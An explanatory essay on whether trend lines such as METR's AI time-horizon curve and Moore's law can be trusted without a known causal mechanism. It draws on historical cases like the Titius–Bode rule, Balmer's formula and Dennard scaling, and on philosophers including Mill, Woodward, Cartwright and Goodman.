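# Whether AI trend lines need a causal mechanism to be trusted

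## The dispute over unexplained trend lines

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by its time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Task length is measured by the working time a human expert would need. On a logarithmic plot, the horizons of the best models since 2019 lie close to a straight line, which had reached tasks of about a work week by November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The dispute is over whether the line's straightness so far is a good enough reason to extend it if nobody can say exactly why it has been straight.

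Other measures of AI progress behave similarly, and people rely heavily on them to forecast what AI will be able to do and when. Some forecasters think a trend line with a good record should be trusted until someone shows a reason for it to bend. Others think it should be trusted very little until someone explains what drives it and why those drivers will last. The dispute predates AI, and most of the useful evidence comes from other fields.

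### Lines, drivers and mechanisms

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from ten hours to twenty. Growth by a constant percentage therefore appears as a straight line. If a time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/T), and its logarithm rises in proportion to t. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* converts to growth of about 3.3 times a year. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update, which is equivalent to growth of about ten times a year.

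Extrapolation means extending such a line beyond its data, where small differences in slope matter a lot. Over two years, a task length of one 40-hour week grows to about eleven weeks if it doubles every seven months, but to about a hundred weeks, or two years of full-time work, if it doubles every 3.6 months.

A driver is an input whose growth helps to produce the trend, such as money, researchers, chips or data. A mechanism is an account of how the drivers produce the trend, detailed enough to predict what would happen if one of them changed. Early case counts in an epidemic also make a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Someone who knows only the line might extend it past the population of the country, but someone who knows how fast the infection spreads and how many people can still catch it can estimate where the line will bend before the data show it. The blogger Scott Alexander uses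 this example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He thinks that understanding the process is the best way to forecast it. Where nobody understands the process, he falls back on the Lindy rule, which assumes by default that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

Forecasters often describe the choice between trend line and mechanism as a choice between the outside view and the inside view. Both ideas come from research on why plans overrun. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed in *Intuitive Prediction* that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even after missing many deadlines. They blamed the internal approach, now called the inside view, in which the planner reasons from the parts of the particular project. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather is good.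 Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people are bad at judging that combined chance by intuition. Their remedy was the external approach, now called the outside view, which sets the parts aside and asks how long such projects usually take.

Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to keep the inside view but move its estimate towards the average of similar cases, by an amount that depends on how good the forecaster's judgment is. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while novels of that type sell 4,000 on average. Given two manuscripts, the editor can pick the better seller 80% of the time, which gives a predictability of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

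Trend extrapolation fits the outside view less well than it seems to, though people tend to classify it that way. An editor who takes the outside view of a novel uses an average from many other novels, whereas someone who extends METR's line uses the past of a single case. The equivalent of Kahneman and Tversky's question would be how long lines like this one usually stay straight. Answering it requires a collection of lines, including ones that broke, and a decision about which lines are alike. METR's could be grouped with other AI benchmarks, with the price of computer chips, or with everything that has ever grown exponentially for six years. Kahneman and Tversky recognized that a broad class gives better statistics but may be too mixed to be informative about the case at hand. They also noted that directly relevant data of this kind are always missing in long-term forecasting, because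 the outcomes lie in the distant future.

### Beaten into it

Joel Becker, a METR researcher, gives the most candid statement of the straight-line position in *Straight lines on graphs*. He doesn't claim to have an argument that would convert a sceptic. Most people, he says, start out suspicious of the idea that AI progress is regular, and "have the intuition beaten into them". They make half-conscious guesses about what will come next, and after a few rounds they notice that extrapolating the line has been more accurate.

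In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, suspected that progress had sped up, so she publicly set her median forecast slightly higher, at 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that within weeks METR had estimated the next model in the same series at about 12 hours, and her forecast already felt much too conservative. The estimate was very noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, the case is awkward for both sides. Her judgment was too conservative, which is Becker's point, but the long-run trend gave an even lower forecast. A steeper line fitted to more recent data did well, but the principle of trusting straight lines doesn't specify which data to fit.

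Becker is more careful than his slogan suggests. He says there are only about 20 effective data points, too few to tell whether the apparent steepening around 2024 is a real break or noise. His starting belief, which he doesn't take as literal truth, is that different AI abilities improve at similar rates even where their current levels are far apart. He has also explored causes, including in a paper with two co-authors on what would happen if growth in computing power slowed. He starts from the trend line and expects anyone who departs from it to explain why. Alexander likewise thinks that anyone who says the trend will stop short of some alarming level should produce a model or explain why the Lindy rule doesn't apply.

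This experience is some evidence for trusting trend lines, because the line came closer to the outcome than the guess did. But beating an uninformed guess is a low bar, and a few years of success is weak evidence for a ten-year forecast. The experience is also a selected sample, since people who trusted a line that then broke do not go on to write posts in favour of lines. One of Becker's readers replied to his post with Gordon Moore's quip that "Moore's law" had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks straight on semi-log paper. People who look for straight lines will find some, and those lines will fit past data well because they were chosen for being straight.

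### "A wizard did it"

The best-known opponent of unexplained trend lines is David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing. In his TED talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch (2009) warned that when someone says a statistical trend will continue but offers no "hard-to-vary account" of its cause, "you're being told a wizard did it".

An account is hard to vary if you can't change its details and still fit the facts. "AI improves because the labs hire clever people" is easy to vary, since it would fit a doubling every four months, every four years, or no progress at all. "Ability rises by this much for each tenfold increase in computing power, and computing power has been growing at this rate" is harder to vary. It predicts a particular slowdown if the growth of computing power halves, and it would be wrong if that slowdown didn't follow.

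Critics who follow Deutsch argue that when two trends conflict, we can judge which will continue only by knowing their causes. They often illustrate this by extending an unexplained trend. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, a 300-fold increase in three years. Two more such periods would take it to $2.7 quadrillion in 2032. World output is now about $111 trillion and has a trend of 3 or 4% growth a year, so the two trends can't both continue.

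This example works as an argument against extending a line indefinitely, but few straight-liners do that. Going from $30 billion to $2.7 quadrillion takes more than sixteen doublings, while a forecast for next year usually needs only a few. Becker's side ought to concede the narrower point that everyone who uses trend lines sensibly has some idea of where they must stop, and that this idea comes from something other than the line itself.

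Deutsch's own view is more radical than that of many people who quote him. In the interview that Walker published as *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch rejects all induction, meaning any inference from past instances to future ones. He also argues that the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle, because it depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. A forecaster of energy supply in 1900 could not have included nuclear power. Even a forecaster who somehow knew about it might have expected reactors to replace coal and wrongly ruled out global warming, because nobody in 1900 could foresee an environmental movement that turned people against reactors.

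Deutsch's argument applies to causal models as well as trend lines. The 1900 forecaster who reasons from reactors to clean air has a decent mechanism and still fails. AI research is itself the growth of knowledge, so on Deutsch's premises a causal model of AI progress should be nearly as vulnerable as an extrapolated trend line. He does allow conditional forecasts, such as predicting the orbit of Mars provided that nothing intervenes. Someone who wants a mechanism before believing an AI forecast can consistently ask what has to stay the same for the line to continue. But Deutsch's argument doesn't support asking for a mechanism and then treating the forecast as unconditional.

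### Knowing the height without knowing what it means

Another objection is that even if every trend line continued forever, people couldn't tell from the lines what future systems will be able to do. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this objection while granting that a line that has been steady for many years will often hold for another year or two. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, follows a good straight line, but people have to build a system to find out what it can do at a given perplexity. Nobody could have said in advance which perplexity goes with which standard of chess, and nobody knows which level goes with the ability to kill everyone.

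Time horizons are partly an attempt to fix this, because an hour of human work means more to a reader than a unit of perplexity, but the fix is incomplete. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps and look identical on the plot. The trend's slope is more reliable than its height. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's November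 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Performance on a benchmark also differs from performance on a job. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The trend line describes METR's tasks, so this gap doesn't refute it. But "a work week" on the chart can't be read as a week of ordinary office work, and even a perfect explanation of the line's slope would not close the gap.

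### What counts as having a mechanism

Much of the argument between Becker's side and Deutsch's turns on how much explanation each has in mind. The word "mechanism" covers at least four things, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Naming the drivers. This tells you what to watch.
2. Measuring how fast the drivers grow. This tells you when one of them starts to slow.
3. Having a formula from drivers to output. This tells you how much a slowdown will cost.
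4. Having a theory of why the formula holds. This tells you whether to trust the formula under conditions that nobody has tried yet.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a formula without a theory behind it to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers, given METR's finding that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. She treats overall capability as training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. If the total growth rate doubles while compute growth stays the same, growth from better methods must more than double, and she takes a factor of 2 to 3. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. Labour alone must then rise by the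 square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.

That is a real mechanism in the sense that it is a formula for calculating a number from inputs. But the square root is an assumption from a model that Cotra herself calls very simple. The model does not explain why labour and compute should trade off in that way, or why they should continue to do so when AI does most of the labour. Alexander draws similar distinctions in what AI forecasters know. They know how data centres work and what they cost, but they are unsure how long researchers can keep finding new sources of training data. Scaling laws are regularities that link a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, and he calls the reason they hold at all entirely opaque.

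Deutsch's complaint applies to hardly any AI trend line if naming the drivers counts as an explanation. If only a theory counts, it applies to nearly all of them, and Becker could fairly reply that he would have to wait a very long time before forecasting anything. Most of the practical disagreement is about the middle of the list, where measured inputs and a rough formula might or might not forecast better than the trend line alone.

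Old trend lines can be used to check whether a trend needs a known cause to be trusted. For each one, the check should establish what the line was, what people knew about its causes, what someone who simply extended it would have predicted, what someone who insisted on a mechanism would have predicted, and what happened. Establishing what people knew about the causes needs the most care. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people who already know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, and an explanation found after a line has bent will look as if it had been available before. The check should therefore count only what people had worked out by the date of the forecast.

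## Planetary distances and other regularities found before their causes

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Daniel Titius pointed out that the planets' distances from the Sun follow a pattern, which his colleague Johann Elert Bode soon made famous. In astronomical units (AU), where 1 is the Earth's distance from the Sun, the pattern is:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on outwards. Mercury's distance is just the 0.4. To make Jupiter and Saturn fit, Titius had to skip n = 3, where nobody had seen a planet. Neither man could explain the pattern, although Bode thought the Founder of the universe would not have left the space at n = 3 empty.

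| Body | Discovered | n | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | antiquity | none | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | antiquity | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | – | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | antiquity | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres | 1801 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | antiquity | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | antiquity | 5 | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus | 1781 | 6 | 19.6 | 19.22 | +2% |
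| Neptune | 1846 | 7 | 38.8 | 30.07 | +29% |

Uranus, discovered in 1781, was almost exactly where the rule puts the next planet after Saturn. Bode then urged astronomers to search the gap between Mars and Jupiter, and in 1801 Ceres was found there. If a rule's distances double at each step, a planet placed at random falls within 2% of one of them only about 6% of the time, so Uranus was a real success. Ceres was a weaker one, because astronomers soon found many more bodies in the same gap, and one of the largest, Vesta, is at 2.36 AU rather than the predicted 2.8. Still, both of the rule's predictions had come true by 1801, and for the next 45 years anyone who had rejected it for lacking a mechanism would have seemed wrong.

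Astronomers then found Neptune by using a mechanism. Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory of gravitation, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. Johann Galle looked there in September 1846 and found Neptune the same night. Le Verrier had started from a distance close to the one in the Titius–Bode rule, and so put the planet too far out. But Galle needed only its direction in the sky, which Le Verrier had calculated by applying Newton's theory to the observed motion of Uranus.

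### Two patterns that held

Other patterns that were just as unexplained at first have survived, so the lack of a known cause can't explain why the Titius–Bode rule failed. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published his third law of planetary motion: the square of a planet's year, measured in Earth years, equals the cube of its distance from the Sun in AU. Kepler had no correct account of why this was true, and Newton didn't derive it from gravitation until 1687. Yet the law also works for planets discovered long after Kepler's death. Neptune, which broke the Titius–Bode rule, was discovered more than two centuries after Kepler published his law, and the law gives its year to within 0.1%. Its distance of 30.07 AU implies a year of 164.9 Earth years, and the actual figure is 164.8.

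Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, had even less to go on. Glowing hydrogen gives off light only at particular wavelengths, and he had four of them, at 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres. In 1885 he found that one formula produces all four:

wavelength = 364.5 × m² / (m² − 4)

With m = 3 this is 364.5 × 9/5, or 656.1. Setting m to 4, 5 and 6 gives 486.0, 433.9 and 410.1. Larger values of m correctly predict further lines in the ultraviolet. The 4 in the formula is 2², and in 1888 Johannes Rydberg published a general version that allows other whole numbers in place of the 2. Replacing the 2 with 1 gives a separate family of lines starting at 121.5 nanometres, and Theodore Lyman discovered the first of them in 1906. The formula had no explanation until 1913, when Niels Bohr proposed that a hydrogen atom emits light as its electron drops between fixed energy levels. His model also yielded the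 constant that Balmer and Rydberg had to fit to measurements.

### Telling them apart in advance

Neither the number of data points nor success on new cases would have helped anyone choose between these patterns. The Titius–Bode rule and Kepler's third law rested on the same six planets, and Balmer had only four spectral lines. The Titius–Bode rule had also succeeded twice on new cases, which is usually the best test of a formula.

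The number of adjustments and the size of the errors were better warning signs. Titius needed three numbers (0.4, 0.3 and 2), an empty slot and an exception for Mercury to fit six planets. If Mercury followed the sequence, it would have n = −1, which puts it at 0.55 AU, about 40% too far out. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, remark that the only reason to treat Mercury differently is that it improves the fit. Balmer fitted one number and made no exceptions. Kepler's law, in his units, has no constant to fit, only the powers.

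Astronomers before Titius already knew that Mars was nearer to 1.5 AU from the Sun than the rule's 1.6, and Saturn nearer to 9.5 than 10. So the rule was off by about 5% for planets whose distances they could measure much more precisely, whereas Balmer's formula matched his lines to the nearest nanometre. Anyone in 1766 could also have tested the rule on Jupiter's four large moons. Each is 1.6 to 1.8 times as far out as the one before, which is regular but isn't doubling. Kepler's third law works for those moons too, once its constant allows for Jupiter's mass.

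These signs justify suspicion, but they can't settle whether the rule is real. Hayes and Tremaine recount that two statisticians used the same method to estimate the odds that it was real rather than an accident. I. J. Good got odds of between 300 and 700 to 1 in favour in 1969, while Bradley Efron got 8 to 5. Good took an accident to mean planets scattered evenly on a logarithmic scale, while Efron took it to mean planets whose spacing widens outwards, as it does for every neighbouring pair in the solar system except Neptune and Pluto. The result depended almost entirely on that choice. Efron also complained about having to fit "a three-parameter curve of uncertain form to ten points with three exceptions".

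Hayes and Tremaine simulated thousands of planetary systems, each with nine planets placed at random between 0.2 and 50 AU. They discarded systems whose planets were too close together to be stable and fitted a curve of the Titius–Bode type to the rest. Without the stability test, the real solar system's misfit was a third to a sixth of the random average, but this advantage mostly disappeared as the test grew stricter. When the fit to every system could include one gap and leave out three planets, the advantage returned, at tenfold or more. Hayes and Tremaine think this comparison is unfair because astronomers had designed those exceptions for our own system.

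They conclude that stable planetary systems tend to have regular spacing. If each planet keeps others out of a zone proportional to its distance from the Sun, and the planets are as tightly packed as this allows, each orbit will be larger than the last by a constant ratio. A zone reaching a third of the planet's distance on either side gives a ratio of exactly 2. Work on planets around other stars supports this. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications for the search* (2020) compares real systems with 900 random ones and argues that planets in the systems that fit the relation have influenced one another's orbits. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) reports that random systems with realistic spacing fit such a law about as well as some real ones do. So the pattern probably did have a cause, but one that constrains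 spacing too loosely to determine where the next planet will be.

Refitting the formula didn't fix this. In 1913 the astronomer Mary Blagg replaced the ratio of 2 with 1.7275 and added a correction curve drawn from the data. Her version puts Neptune at 30.13 AU, which is very accurate, but she had used Neptune in the fit. It puts Pluto, which nobody had yet discovered, about 6% too far out.

### Mill's limits on an unexplained law

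The philosopher John Stuart Mill published *A System of Logic* in 1843, three years before the discovery of Neptune. He used the term "empirical law" for a regularity that people have observed but hesitate to rely on in very different cases, because they can't see why it should hold. Some empirical laws are known to be causal and may yet be derived from simpler causal laws. Mill considered these only slightly less certain than the simpler laws. He thought a regularity not known to be causal was far less certain, and shouldn't be trusted beyond "the limits of time, place, and circumstance" of the observations.

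Mill's reason is that a regularity usually depends on both causal laws and which causes are present in what proportions, which he called their collocation. Kepler's laws follow from the Sun's attraction together with each planet's original motion, and a different ratio between the two would have produced different orbits. Similarly, the generalisation that coal lies only on certain kinds of strata may be true everywhere on Earth, but that is not evidence about coal on another planet, where the rocks could have formed in a different order. People who don't know the causes of a regularity don't know which arrangement it depends on, so they can't tell when that arrangement has changed.

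Mill thought that an unexplained regularity could still be extended, though only to nearby cases. In the chapter *Of The Extension Of Derivative Laws To Adjacent Cases*, he asks what entitles us to expect the sun to rise tomorrow. If it has risen for five thousand years, anything that could stop it tomorrow must have been building up or approaching all that time without any visible effect, and then become overwhelming in a single day. No cause in our experience behaves like that. But over the next twenty thousand years a slow process could add up, or a distant body could arrive, so the prediction that the sun will still rise then is much weaker, even for someone who knows about the Sun and the Earth's rotation. Someone who knew only that days keep coming could still extend the pattern, but not as far. Mill compares this with a bedridden person who can hear Niagara Falls but has never seen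 it, and who might suppose that the sound will last for ever. If they knew that the water was wearing away a barrier of rock, they could calculate when the sound must stop.

Mill would extend an unexplained regularity to new places only where the same individual cause is probably at work. If astronomers found a new planet among the known ones, or a little beyond them, he would expect it to spin on its axis, since the others all do and probably got their spin from a common origin. By that standard, the gap at 2.8 AU was the safest place to apply the Titius–Bode rule, Uranus was one step outside the observed range, and Neptune was two steps outside it. The results fit Mill's advice quite well, though with only three cases the fit could be luck.

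A rising trend line is harder to fit into Mill's scheme than the sunrise, because the next point on a line that doubles is a value nobody has observed, whereas tomorrow's sunrise is the same kind of event as today's. Even a forecast for next month, though close in time, involves new circumstances. Read strictly, Mill's rule allows very little extension of such a line without knowledge of its causes, and it doesn't specify how many doublings would be too many.

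Mill held, however, that a regularity can be safe to predict from and still be no guide to action. Night always follows day, but day doesn't cause night, since both result from the Earth's rotation. A second sun could therefore give us endless day without causing night.

### Woodward's test of intervention

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that a relation between X and Y is explanatory if it continues to hold when an intervention changes X. He calls such a relation invariant. The intervention must affect Y only through X and must not coincide with other causes of Y.

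A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, because low atmospheric pressure produces both. Turning the dial by hand doesn't change the weather, so the reading doesn't explain the storm. A generalization that holds under irrelevant changes may not explain anything either. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true whatever the weather, but it would be invariant in Woodward's sense only if putting any other coin in my pocket turned that coin into a dime.

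Invariance comes in degrees. An equation for a plant's height may hold for modest changes in water and fertiliser but fail in a flood or at 1,000°C. Woodward says it still explains the plant's height within its range, even if nobody knows where the range ends or why the equation works. He adds that Coulomb's law of electric force also breaks down at very small distances, so the two differ only in degree. Invariance within a range is a much weaker requirement than Deutsch's demand for a hard-to-vary account. Kepler's third law meets it without Newton's theory, because moving a satellite into a higher orbit lengthens its period by the amount the law gives. A formula that predicts output from its drivers would also meet it, provided the formula still held when somebody changed the drivers.

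Past data may be unable to show whether it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives an example with three quantities. In one model X drives Y, and X and Y together drive Z:

Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V

Suppose Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V stand for everything else. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. A second model could keep the equation for Y but use this shorter one for Z. Both models imply exactly the same correlations, so no amount of data from an undisturbed system can show which is right. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, d is 7, and Z rises by 7 in both models when X rises by 1. But if someone leaves X alone and raises Y by 1, Z rises by 3 in the first model and not at all in the second.

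So a forecaster who only wants to know what comes next can use the barometer, or either model, as long as nobody interferes. A person who wants to change the outcome needs an invariant relation, and so does a forecaster who expects somebody else to change the inputs. Economists took up the point in the forecaster's case.

### Cartwright against the fundamental laws

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gives a reason to doubt that deeper explanations make better forecasts. In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* she attacks the view that the fundamental laws of physics describe what actually happens. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. But if the bodies also carry electric charge, neither that law nor Coulomb's law alone correctly describes how they move. Adding "provided that no other forces act" would fix the law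 of gravitation, but it would then cover very few real situations. Cartwright thinks phenomenological laws, which describe how particular systems behave, can be much truer to the facts, because people adjust them to fit those systems with all their causes acting at once.

Carl Hoefer replies that the recent history and present state of physics give strong and varied evidence that universal fundamental laws do exist. A forecaster can use Cartwright's argument without settling that question. Predicting from a fundamental law requires listing every other cause at work and knowing how they combine. Where that list is incomplete, a formula fitted to the system itself may predict better. In the discovery of Neptune, however, the fundamental law did better. Uranus was departing from the ellipse given by Kepler's phenomenological law, and astronomers needed Newton's law to work out why. But fundamental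 laws are unusually easy to apply to the solar system, because gravity is almost the only force that matters there.

Cartwright doubts fundamental laws but not causes. In another essay she argues that without causal laws nobody could tell an effective strategy from an ineffective one. Customers of one teachers' insurance company live longer than average, which helps predict how long a customer will live, but buying a policy wouldn't lengthen anyone's life.

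### Goodman's emeralds

Mill, Woodward and Cartwright all assume that people know which regularity they have observed. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the data don't settle even that. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains the problem using his invented word "grue", which describes an object that is green and has been observed before now, or is blue and has not. Suppose someone has examined a thousand emeralds and all were green. They were all grue as well. If observed instances support a generalisation, these support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green", and the first implies that the next emerald will be blue. The encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry* identifies the principle at fault as the ordinary one that we can expect the proportion found so far to hold in the remaining cases.

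A trend line has grue-like rivals too. "Doubles every seven months until the end of this year, then stays flat" fits every past observation exactly as well as "doubles every seven months". Most people would dismiss the first as contrived, and they would be right if there were no reason to expect a change at that date, but the grounds for dismissing it have to come from outside the data. Causal laws have the same problem, since a law that changes at the end of the year would also fit everything seen so far. Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it far more often to generalise from observed cases to new ones. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this fails to solve the problem. Even if Goodman's answer succeeded, it would be of limited help with a measure invented a year or two ago.

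The choice of quantity matters as much as the choice of curve. In the Titius–Bode rule, a planet's distance from the Sun minus 0.4 astronomical units doubles from one planet to the next. This is roughly the distance from Mercury's orbit, and the theory of gravity provides no reason to measure from there. The distances from the Sun do not make a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The scale of the axis matters too. METR's line is straight when equal steps represent equal multiples of human working time, but Fithian found that tenfold steps in task length are far from equally hard for AI models. If the same results were plotted against difficulty, they could form a curve, and extending the trend would then give a different forecast.

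## Moore's law and the predictions of its end

Moore's law is the best-known trend line in technology, and people have applied the name to at least four quantities: transistors per chip, cost per transistor, clock speed and computation per dollar. For decades all four improved together, so few people needed to say which one they meant. Then clock speed stopped rising in the mid-2000s because of a physical limit that engineers had known about since 1974. Transistor counts kept growing, as they had despite many earlier predictions of a limit.

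### What Moore claimed

An integrated circuit is a set of transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Gordon Moore, then research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a circuit should have to minimize the cost of each. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging more widely, but it also makes the circuit more likely to have a defect that ruins it. Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. He drew this trend line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

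Five data points are weak evidence for a thousandfold increase, but Moore also checked for obstacles. Existing methods could fit a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He thought defects were an engineering problem and saw no physical barrier to reducing them. On heat, he argued that smaller circuits can run faster on the same power per unit area, which stayed true for about forty years.

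A memory chip did reach 65,000 components in 1975, though the Electrochemical Society notes that it used a technology well outside the mainstream. The Society puts the actual pace since 1965 at one doubling every 17 months.

Moore's *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) attributed a 20-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 to larger chips and a 32-fold increase to finer lines. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, but the total was about 65,000-fold, so the remaining factor of 100 had to come from design that wasted less of the chip's area. Moore saw no reason for the first two to slow down, and at their past rates they alone would double the number of components every 1.7 years. But the latest chips had little wasted space left, so he thought better design could contribute only another factor of four. He predicted that the pace would slow to about one doubling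 every two years by 1980.

Someone who extended the line in 1975 would have predicted ten more doublings in ten years, while Moore's two-year pace gave five. The forecasts differ by a factor of 32, and Moore's was much closer. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, found that transistor counts on Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years since the first one in 1971.

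Intel's *Press Kit* now states the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If a chip's price stays flat while its number of transistors doubles every two years, the cost per transistor falls by 29% a year. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, also doubled almost every two years in the 1990s. The familiar figure of 18 months comes from Moore's colleague David House, who was estimating how quickly overall performance would double with both more transistors and faster clocks.

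### Limits that gave way

Physicists and engineers have predicted many times that transistors would stop shrinking, usually citing a specific reason. Lengths here are in microns (thousandths of a millimetre) or nanometres (thousandths of a micron).

- **1972, transistor size.** Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that a transistor's channel, the path that its current takes, could not be much shorter than a quarter of a micron. In anything smaller, the voltage would break through the thin insulating layer or force current across a channel that was meant to be off. Designers lowered the voltage and found that thinner insulators would work, and by 2001 the shortest channels were about 65 nanometres.
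- **1977, printing with light.** Experts calculated that optical lithography, which prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, could not make features much smaller than 1.4 microns. Better lenses and light-sensitive coatings took it past that within a decade.
- **1999, gate leakage.** A transistor's gate switches the current on and off through an insulating layer, which was becoming so thin that electrons could tunnel through it. The industry's roadmap warned of a wall at 100 nanometres by 2005. In 2007 Intel began selling chips with a different insulator, which has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer.
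- **2001, atomic dimensions.** The roadmap listed channels of 9 nanometres, or about 40 silicon atoms, for 2016, and called this a challenge to the most optimistic projections. This limit has largely held. Gropp's lecture *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling* shows later editions postponing their targets for channel length by three years and then by five. Chipmakers kept adding transistors by standing the channel upright and packing the parts around it more tightly.

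The lithography forecast shows best how a sound physical argument could fail. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructs it from the standard formula for the smallest feature a lens can print:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The smallest feature a lens can print is k × wavelength / numerical aperture, where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens and k depends on factors such as the coating. In 1977 experts took k to be 1 and thought 0.24 microns was the shortest practical wavelength. A larger lens would print finer lines but reduce the depth of focus, the margin for error in placing the silicon. This depth is 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture², and manufacturers wanted it to be three times the size of the smallest feature. That requires a numerical aperture of 0.5/3, or 0.167, which makes the smallest feature 0.24/0.167,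 or 1.44 microns.

The formula was right, and engineers still use it. But lenses reached a numerical aperture of 0.43, manufacturers learned to work with less depth of focus, and better coatings brought k below 0.5 in research settings. With those values, the formula gives less than 0.28 microns. Henderson argues that experts had mistaken the current performance of lenses, coatings and factories for absolute limits. IBM had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which was expected to replace optical lithography.

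By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected to reach it within three or four years. They were wrong again. SemiWiki describes X-ray lithography as a blind alley that rested on the false assumption that light could not print features smaller than 0.25 microns, and notes that optical methods had since reached the 14-nanometre generation. Lithographers joke that the death of their technology is always seven years away, according to SPIE's *FAB Expectations*.

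Extending the trend line would have worked much better. In 1988, *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations*, from Bell Labs, reported that the smallest features had been shrinking by about 13% a year and extended that trend to 0.1 microns around 2000. The industry was producing lines of about 0.13 microns in 2001.

### Dennard scaling and why it ended

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and reduce its voltage in the same proportion. Suppose they divide every length and every voltage by 1.4:

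1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. Its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, falls by a factor of 1.4.
3. It switches 1.4 times as fast, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
4. The power it uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed. This changes by 1/1.4 × 1/2 × 1.4, which is one half.
5. Twice as many transistors at half the power each use the same total power as before.

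Each generation therefore brought twice the transistors and a 40% faster clock with no extra heat. But this depends on reducing the voltage, and a transistor still leaks some current below its threshold voltage. Even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, it takes 60 millivolts to cut that current tenfold. Making the transistor smaller doesn't improve this figure, because it depends on temperature. Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.28 volts would therefore multiply the leakage by a hundred.

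Designers had to stop lowering the threshold, and the supply voltage soon stopped falling too, at about one volt. If voltage stays constant in step 4, the power per transistor is multiplied by 1/1.4 × 1 × 1.4 = 1, so it doesn't fall. Twice as many transistors would then use twice the power on the same area of silicon. The roadmap already allowed high-performance processors 130 watts in 2001, and there was little room to go higher. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) identifies power as the main reason that clock speeds stalled.

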